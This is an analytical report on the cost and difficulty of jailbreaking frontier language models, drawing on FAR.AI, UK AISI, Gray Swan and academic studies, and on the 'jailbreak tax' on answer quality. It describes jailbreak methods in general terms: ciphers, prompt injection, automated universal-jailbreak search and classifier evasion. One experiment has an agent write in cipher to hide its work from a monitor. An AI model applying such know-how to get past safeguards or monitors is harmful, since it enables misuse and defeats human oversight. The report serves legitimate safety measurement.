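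Suppose, for example, that each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker tries every candidate on 10 requests, and one candidate in ten does well enough that the attacker makes another 100 attempts with it. The average is then 10 + (1/10 × 100) = 20 attempts per candidate, which costs $1. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker should expect to test 50 candidates and spend $50 to find one.

If better safeguards made working candidates half as common, the expected cost would double from $50 to $100. If the developer instead halved its prices, the cost would fall to $25 with no change to the safeguards. A dollar figure therefore partly reflects the model's price, so it is less suitable for tracking safeguards over several years of falling prices.

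The full calculation corrects for near-copies. If ten candidate jailbreaks work on each of two models, but the first model's ten are all variations of one trick and the second's are all different, the second model has more separate weaknesses. An attacker searching at random will probably find one sooner. Timm and colleagues therefore measure how many techniques the working candidates share and raise the estimated effort when the overlap is large.

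| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

These estimates rank the models in the same order as the simple averages, but they can rank the harm areas differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest area, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. In the second estimate, which discounts near-copies, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where the search found any jailbreaks, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were so similar that they lowered the average cost but counted for little in this estimate.

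The amounts also depend on assumptions about how the attacker searches. An attacker who put every candidate through the full reliability test would pay roughly five to eleven times the amounts in the table. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro was always the second cheapest, so the ranking is more reliable than any single amount.

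### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI reports a minimum cost of about $14,200 for finding a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost they could measure. When a search finds nothing, the observed success rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues report the lower bound instead.

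The bound relies on the statistical rule of three. If n random tries produce no success, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, because if the rate were 3/n, the chance of no success in n tries would be about e^−3, or 5%.

In the invented example, testing a candidate costs $1 on average. If 1,000 candidates all fail, the success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 candidates, at a cost of at least $333. The same reasoning would give a lower bound of $33 if the researchers had stopped after 100 failures, and $3,333 after 10,000. These bounds differ only because of the size of the experiment, since the model and its safeguards are the same in all three cases.

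The $14,200 figure also depends on the size of the search. FAR.AI gives it for all twelve combinations of model and harm area in which it found no universal jailbreak, and a larger search that also found none would have produced a higher number. The twelve include biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models FAR.AI ranks as weakest. Claude Fable 5 has the same figure for biology, but this does not show that it and Grok are equally well protected against biological misuse.

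The bound applies to the average cost of picking combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection. An attacker could get lucky and pay much less, or search in another way that costs less on average. If the collection contains no universal jailbreak for a model, this search won't find one, however much the attacker spends.

FAR.AI's headline result, that the cost varies by more than a hundredfold, compares an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 with a lower bound of $14,200, a ratio of about 245. Using the second estimate for both numbers gives a ratio of about 70 to 140 for Grok, depending on the harm area, and about 25 to 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gaps could be much wider, because the larger number in each ratio is only a minimum.

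### What the figures miss

FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the graders by labelling 600 answers by hand and then reviewing every disagreement. The graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they reported.

The graders' misses matter because a jailbreak must be graded successful on 54 of 72 requests, or 75%, to pass. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 55 and barely pass, while one that worked on 65, or 90%, would score about 50 and fail. In biology, where the graders missed a third of real successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 48 and fail. The misses can't be that even in practice, because ten expert-designed jailbreaks passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the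 effective standard was probably stricter than 75%, and some of the blanks for biology may be grading errors.

Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros of the two strongest models. The hand-labelled answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers. After the second look, the red-teamers judged that none of these 200 was a real jailbreak.

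The graders also didn't check whether answers were correct, only whether they were specific and relevant, so a detailed recipe with a fatal mistake could pass. Timm and colleagues didn't measure uplift either, so their test doesn't show how much a jailbroken model would help someone who already has a search engine and textbooks. They argue that the gap between the models is too large for this to change the ranking. UK AISI sets a higher standard when it compares developers and harm areas, requiring answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. For its 40-fold comparison, though, it measured only compliance, which it warns may not indicate real risk.

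FAR.AI's dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has a toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques and write software to combine and grade them, and the figures exclude that labour. They also exclude the risk of getting caught. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for prohibited help, and an attacker who sends thousands of harmful requests is easier to notice than one who sends ten. The figures are therefore too low for most attackers. FAR.AI points out that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

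Leaving out attacks that adapt to the model's replies pushes the figures the other way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive methods cost more to run, but that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models. The test is therefore fairly realistic for weakly defended models, which attackers can break without adaptive methods, but least informative about the strongest ones.

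### Hours, after "none found"

Such a result can leave much unclear, as it does for GPT-5.6 Sol. The universal cyber jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported for this model comes from UK AISI's testing, which OpenAI describes in its GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the models' risks and safeguards. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and reported its findings, and OpenAI made fixes between rounds. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of them got the model to carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The passage doesn't name Sol, but OpenAI says its account of the safeguards covers all three GPT-5.6 models unless it names one.

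OpenAI had already looked for such jailbreaks using several kinds of automated search, which took computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. At an illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, that would come to $700,000, or about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. The total covers the whole programme, so it isn't the cost of finding one jailbreak.

OpenAI scored jailbreaks by how many tasks an attacker could complete on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, while getting past every safeguard over hundreds of steps. This is a stricter test than whether a chat answer looks harmful. The best jailbreak completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says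 it dealt with all their findings before launch.

UK AISI developed its jailbreak within hours partly because it had information that real attackers lack. It could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, it had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider usually learns only that a request failed, and has to guess which layer stopped it and why. The same jailbreak could take an outsider much longer to develop, but the published results don't include a timing without the inside information.

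FAR.AI's testers had only ordinary access and ran their test in the week of July 13. OpenAI reports that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had found, so the two groups did not attack identical systems. FAR.AI's result is evidence that recombining common techniques doesn't easily break GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's result shows that skilled people with good feedback could still break it in a working day or less, and the institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

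UK AISI reported that it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. About two months later, at the end of June, FAR.AI tested the model and found none in any harm area. OpenAI's updates in between may account for part of the difference, but a test with fixed prompts would probably have missed UK AISI's jailbreak anyway.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure of effort. An automated technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026 finds universal jailbreaks in the kind of well-defended system that human testers had spent thousands of hours attacking. An attacker with such a tool mainly needs computing time, queries and the accounts to send them.

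### The latest models

None of the newest figures measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods, and its safety overview says the improvement holds over longer series of actions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure how often the model refuses, not how long an attacker would take to find a prompt that it answers nearly every time.

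Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI models and holds public red-teaming contests, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The attempts include both single messages and longer conversations.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical: chance of success per attempt | Biological: chance of success per attempt |
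|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker seeking chemical weapons help would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of one success against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, because attackers repeat what works and drop what doesn't. One success also doesn't amount to a universal jailbreak. A model could fail on 3% of attempts because many different tricks each work once, or because one trick works every time and the rest never do. The average failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the second is much more dangerous.

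Gray Swan's November 2026 contest shows how unevenly skill is distributed. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of these succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. The success rate also varied by model, from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan's four newest model reports, all from November, cover only OpenAI and Google DeepMind models, so they don't show how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 compares. FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 can't be assumed to apply to Claude Fable 5.2, because a new model can have different weaknesses and safeguards.

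## How model capability changes the difficulty and what a jailbreak yields

A more capable model may be harder to jailbreak, because it is better at recognising what a user really wants. It may also be more useful to an attacker once jailbroken, because it knows more and can do more. The evidence that capability protects a model is weak and mixed, but there is fairly strong evidence that it makes a jailbreak more useful.

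### Capability and robustness

When Davies started working on jailbreaks, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. He reported in 2025 that he had not yet seen evidence that this was the main cause of improvement.

UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well the same models resisted attacks. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that a linear relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies described the same data as showing a mild positive trend, which fits the corresponding correlation of about 0.31. But he thought the trend was far too small to explain the 40-fold rise in expert effort between two models released six months apart. He and the institute instead credit the companies' investment in classifiers and extra training.

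The data come from a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Gray Swan and UK AISI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant. The models acted as agents, so they could use tools and take actions. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Some pairs of models illustrate the weak correlation. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scores better on capability tests, but it wasn't proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.

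Many of these attacks were prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. This differs from a user asking for help with a weapon, so the result may not fully apply to universal jailbreaks.

A later contest produced almost the same result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 newer models. The correlation between a model's GPQA score and the attackers' success rate was −0.31. With only 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.3, so the true relationship could be quite strong or absent.

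Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, both score around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, robustness rose with capability. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. These three models share a developer and presumably much of their safety training. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

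Even among a single developer's models, a newer version isn't always harder to jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an open-weight model to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. Across the two attack methods used against all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest.

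Part of Fable 5's advantage in that ranking came from declining to reply at all. Among prompts that got a reply, an attack that kept adapting to the model's answers worked on 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco also switched to a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the apparent decline. A smaller comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), found that attacks succeeded less often on larger models (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with only seven models this could easily be chance.

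Greater capability can also make a model harder to defend. UK AISI points out that if a developer upgrades the model but not the system that monitors it, an attacker may be able to use a language or code that the model can interpret but the monitor can't.

### When the attacker is also a model

The attackers in the contests were people of widely varying skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers instead, to measure the attacker's capability as well as the target's.

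The researchers trained 22 open-weight models further to remove their refusals, then used them to attack 29 target models, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four methods that imitate human jailbreaking tactics, such as persuading the target or leading up to a request over several messages. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

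Stronger models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their test scores. Stronger models were also harder to attack. Attack success declined gradually as a target's score approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then fell rapidly once the target scored higher.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern. It uses the logit of a score, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Logits stretch out the top and bottom of the scale, so that moving from 95% to 98% counts as a bigger step than moving from 50% to 53%. For the typical target, the curve is:

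capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. A gap of one in the attacker's favour raises it to 72%, and a gap of one in the target's favour lowers it to 7%. The curve of success against the gap is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

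The researchers used the curve to forecast how well a human attacker would do against future models, assuming a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Putting that score and their best model attacker's 62% into the formula gives the following predictions.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success, attacker at 89.8% | Predicted success, attacker at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 89% | 31% |
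| 80% | 64% | 9% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 2% |
| 95% | 11% | under 1% |
| 98% | 2% | under 1% |

If the forecast is right, people will gradually lose the ability to talk future models into misbehaving, and developers will need automated red-teaming to find weaknesses that people can no longer find themselves.

The same curve implies that a deployed model can become easier to jailbreak over time, because attackers can switch to stronger models while the target stays the same. For a target that scores 80%, replacing an attacker model that scores 62% with one that scores 80% raises predicted success from 9% to 31%. An attacker model at 90% would reach 65%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so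 an open attacker model would usually be somewhat weaker than the newest target, but attackers could soon get one that matches an older target.

The forecast for people calls for caution, though, because nobody measured the 89.8% and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how good someone is at jailbreaking. Among the model attackers, success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, and less with scores on the scientific and technical parts, so a person who is mediocre at physics could be an excellent attacker.

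People also learn as they go, whereas each automated attack started afresh on every request. A person who finds a weakness on one request will try it on the next, which is how someone ends up with a universal jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this. Skilled people are still effective attackers. UK AISI's testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of their work on GPT-5.6 in 2026, although they had inside information that would have helped.

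The curve also fits some models badly. Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than their test scores predicted, so the researchers left them out of the forecast. They suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains the difference. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. So even in the study that gives the most weight to capability, a developer's effort could move a model far off the curve.

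### Scaling up attack and defence

Neither kind of study can separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of everything else its developer did. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues came closer in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) by working mainly with Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but share the same design and training data. They tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, as well as models from the newer Qwen2.5 family with up to 14 billion.

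Most of the tests used classification tasks. For example, a model had to decide whether an email was spam, and the attacker added a short string of text to make it answer wrongly. Classification avoids arguments about what counts as a harmful answer, and it is a task that even very small models can do well. It is also directly relevant to the classifiers that developers put around their models.

Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not others. On a task of judging whether a film review was positive, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On a spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task of comparing the lengths of two words. The only test that resembled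 an ordinary jailbreak used versions of Qwen2.5 that already had safety training, and their robustness rose steadily with size.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models adversarially. They attacked a model, added the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, retrained it, and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

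This let them ask whether the attacker or the defender gains more when both use more computing power. For each model size, they plotted the computing power used for adversarial training against the computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes were logarithmic, so a slope of one would mean that the attacker has to double their computing power whenever the defender doubles theirs. The slope was below one at every size they studied, so when the defender doubled their computing power, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice as much.

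Suppose the slope were 0.5. A defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much, and making an attack ten times more expensive would take a hundred times the defence budget. (The 0.5 is only an example, not a measured value.)

The slope compares rates of growth, so it doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about an early version of the work, Gleave (2024) said the defender had to use orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. However, the developer trains a model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search for a new string for each input. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak would also need to search only once, which would remove much of the defender's advantage.

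Defenders may do better in the long run. Larger models took more compute to train against attacks, but they also took more compute to attack, and increasing model size shifted the balance towards the defender. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Larger models were also more robust to a modest change in the attack. When the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness, more than small models did. When the string went at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

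That is a long extrapolation from small models. The attacker's strongest method also required access to the model's internals, which attackers don't have with hosted frontier models. Gleave thought in 2024 that scale wouldn't change the balance much, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. He also suspected that some jailbreaks, especially those that work like social engineering, might get worse as models become more capable.

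### Whether longer reasoning helps

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI tested how this affects robustness in its o-series models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). It applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 prohibited requests and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks worked best. Robustness rose almost steadily as the models used more computing power to reason.

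Reasoning helped less in the contests. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference for o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on. OpenAI tested models from the same series as o3-mini, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the attacks than the models. OpenAI used jailbreaks that were already public, while the contest attacks came from people competing for prizes against agents. FAR.AI also used fixed prompts when it found that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings.

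*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped smaller open models resist prompt injection, but made them less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. A model might include harmful details in its reasoning but leave them out of its answer. Hosted frontier models usually hide their full reasoning, so this is mostly a problem for open-weight models, whose users can see all of it.

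### What each study held fixed

The R² of 0.097 from the first contest and the R² of 0.83 from Panfilov and colleagues measure different things, though they look hard to reconcile. The 0.83 is for the steep curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted between a target's capability and the highest success rate against it.

The contest compared leading models from many companies, which differed in safety training as well as capability. Its R² shows that GPQA scores alone predicted these models' robustness poorly. Panfilov and colleagues held the attack methods and requests fixed, gave every target the same safety instructions, and left the four exceptional Llama models out of their R² calculation. Their models also covered a far wider range, from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. A relationship that is obvious across that range can easily disappear among frontier models with similar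 scores, just as height matters a lot in basketball but predicts little among professional players.

The fit also can't isolate the effect of capability, because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers have usually spent more on safeguards. Howe and colleagues avoided most of this problem by varying only model size and keeping the training the same. They found that size alone was an unreliable defence, but that it was more useful when combined with training against attacks.

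The studies suggest that developers can make a more capable model harder to jailbreak, because it can learn to recognise more kinds of attack and is harder for a weaker attacker to outwit. But developers still have to train the model and build the classifiers, and among current frontier models, differences in that work seem to matter more than differences in capability.

### The jailbreak tax

An attacker also needs good answers. A very elaborate prompt might get past a model's safeguards but confuse the model so much that its answers are wrong.

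Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* and devised a way to measure it. Measuring it on harmful requests is hard because grading bomb instructions takes expertise, and outsiders rarely have an unguarded copy of the model for comparison. The researchers instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They did this by instructing the models to refuse, training them further, or rewording math problems to be about topics such as weapons. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers.

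The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and a jailbroken version gets 45%, the tax is 50%. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax.

The eight attacks tested differed enormously in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Some had almost no effect, while the worst removed up to 92% of its accuracy in mathematics. The most damaging attacks generally used another language model to rewrite the request. Attacks that got past refusals more often were not clearly more or less damaging. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, answered over 99% of the reworded math problems under some attacks, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The mistakes could be hard to notice.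 One jailbroken model worked through a word problem in detail and arrived at 7 instead of 20.

This was mildly reassuring, since it meant that many successful jailbreaks yielded poor answers. Larger models didn't seem likely to solve this problem for attackers. The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B models, and it didn't rise as the mathematics got harder.

### A smaller tax on stronger models

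A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite trend in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, because a real attacker would do the same.

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost an average of 7.7%, or 7.1 percentage points.

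| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT, text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
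| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

An attacker cares most about accuracy after the jailbreak, shown in the jailbroken columns. Averaged over the five tests, it rises from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.6. About 22 points of that rise come from Opus being a better model to begin with, and about 13 come from its smaller jailbreak tax. Jailbreaking Opus would therefore yield considerably more even if the tax were the same for both models. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

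The tax seems to be smaller for stronger models mainly because they understand disguised requests better. Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers. Zhu and colleagues examined answers from three of the models and found that decoding the question successfully correlated strongly with answering it correctly (0.79). Jailbreaks that added more text to the request also tended to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. For jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers, most of the loss had already disappeared by the second-weakest model.

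This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from size. Their most damaging attacks had another model rewrite the request, and if the rewrite muddles or drops part of the question, even a very good model can't recover what is missing. A cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can read it. The two teams also used different models and tasks, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't search through ten ways of asking. Nobody has run both sets of attacks on both sets of models, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

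The averages give every jailbreak equal weight, including the many that Anthropic's classifiers would block. More worryingly, UK AISI's automated technique nearly always got past the biology classifier but reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%. Other jailbreaks that performed well against the classifier reduced accuracy more. One got 84% of requests through on two models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%, while some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% through but reduced accuracy by about a third.

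Zhu and colleagues examined 135 prompts from one run of the automated technique and found practically no relationship between how well a prompt fooled the classifier and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. They suggest that the added text misleads the classifier but leaves the question itself unchanged, so the model can ignore the addition. The result gives defenders little reason to expect that an attacker's extra effort to fool the classifier will distort the prompt and make the answers worse.

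They recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. The advice is more credible because it comes from Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks of its own models yielded poor answers. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI finds also have a low tax, but the institute selects them partly for accurate answers, so they don't show that most jailbreaks have a low tax.

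### Where the losses remain large

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that take more reasoning. Across all the models, they removed 21.8% of normal accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's scores when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 on WMDP Bio. For the three strongest models, jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses on the tests where reasoning helped more, but there were only five tests and they differed in other ways.

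DNA cloning is the clearest exception to the shrinking jailbreak tax. Maximum thinking raised the normal score of Opus 4.6 from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%. The loss from jailbreaking therefore grew from 13 points to 24. A jailbreak may use up some of the effort that a model needs for long chains of reasoning, where a small early mistake can ruin the later steps. Still, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking had a higher jailbroken score than any other model in the study.

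The loss was larger still when the model worked as an agent. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. It had to search the web, hand parts of the work to other agents and combine the results. It normally scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by an average of 40%, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model lost 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice tests.

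This 40% is not a reliable defence, because the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might do much better. They also told the agent to write in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read its work, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A real monitor would probably have caught the rest. The experiment therefore shows that long tasks are harder to do under these jailbreaks, but not what a successful attack would yield.

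OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that the performance loss from a jailbreak can be much smaller. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak, so the jailbreak can't have lowered its score by more than 17 percentage points. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because these were cybersecurity tasks and the jailbreak was different.

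### Why science questions are only a proxy for harm

The questions in the five tests are all harmless. Zhu and colleagues chose biology because many of the jailbreaks were developed to bypass safeguards against biological weapons misuse, and they assume that a jailbroken model loses about as much accuracy on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. That seems reasonable for a cipher, which is equally hard to read whatever the question. It is less certain if the model still partly refuses by giving vague or incomplete answers to questions it recognises as dangerous.

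Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss in performance, because a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. On the four-option WMDP Bio questions, the jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's score from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to allow for guessing raises that loss to 47%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%. So guessing probably makes the difference in loss between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

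Small losses in accuracy matter more in real projects because they involve many steps. Suppose an attacker needs 20 correct answers in a row and can't recognise a mistake. Opus 4.6 normally scores 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, and at that accuracy all 20 answers would be right about 21% of the time. At its jailbroken accuracy of 87.3%, this falls to about 7%. An attacker can improve the odds by asking the same question several times or checking the answer with another model, but someone with little expertise would find it hard to know which answers to check.

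A multiple-choice test also leaves out most of what makes a weapon difficult to build. Someone has to ask the right questions, obtain materials and make the instructions work in a laboratory. UK AISI came closer to measuring this when it asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. Running the same experiment with and without a jailbreak would measure what an attacker loses by using one much better than a multiple-choice test does.

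## Why attackers are expected to spend more on stronger models

Finding a universal jailbreak can take hours of expert work or thousands of dollars in queries, but reusing it costs very little, so an attacker can spread the cost of the search over every later use. A $20,000 search would come to $2,000 per task if the attacker completed ten tasks before the jailbreak stopped working, and $20 per task if they completed a thousand. A narrow jailbreak may be cheaper to find, but it unlocks fewer tasks to spread the cost over.

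### When a search pays for itself

As a simple illustration, an attack pays if:

C < v × n × (1 − d)

Here C is the cost to jailbreak, v is what the attacker gains from each task, n is the number of tasks completed before the jailbreak stops working, and d is the jailbreak tax. The right-hand side is the most an attacker should be willing to spend on the search. The numbers in this table are invented.

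| Case | Gain per task (v) | Tasks (n) | Jailbreak tax (d) | Most worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $20 | 200 | 30% | $2,800 |
| Stronger model | $100 | 200 | 30% | $14,000 |
| Stronger model, smaller tax | $100 | 200 | 10% | $18,000 |
| The same, but the developer reacts sooner | $100 | 20 | 10% | $1,800 |

When each task becomes five times as valuable, the attacker can justify spending five times as much. A smaller jailbreak tax raises this limit further, and Zhu and colleagues found that the tax shrinks on most tests as models improve. In the last row, the developer stops the attacker after 20 tasks instead of 200, which more than cancels the increase even though the jailbreak is no harder to find.

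The gain per task depends on the cost of production as well as the market price of what the model produces. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software vulnerabilities with AI, separates the two and includes checking the model's output in the cost. Suppose a jailbroken model suggests 100 vulnerabilities, and each suggestion costs $2 to generate and $8 to check. If five are real, the attacker pays $200 for each real one. If a better model gets 20 right, the cost falls to $50. The attacker's profit rises even if the price of a vulnerability stays the same.

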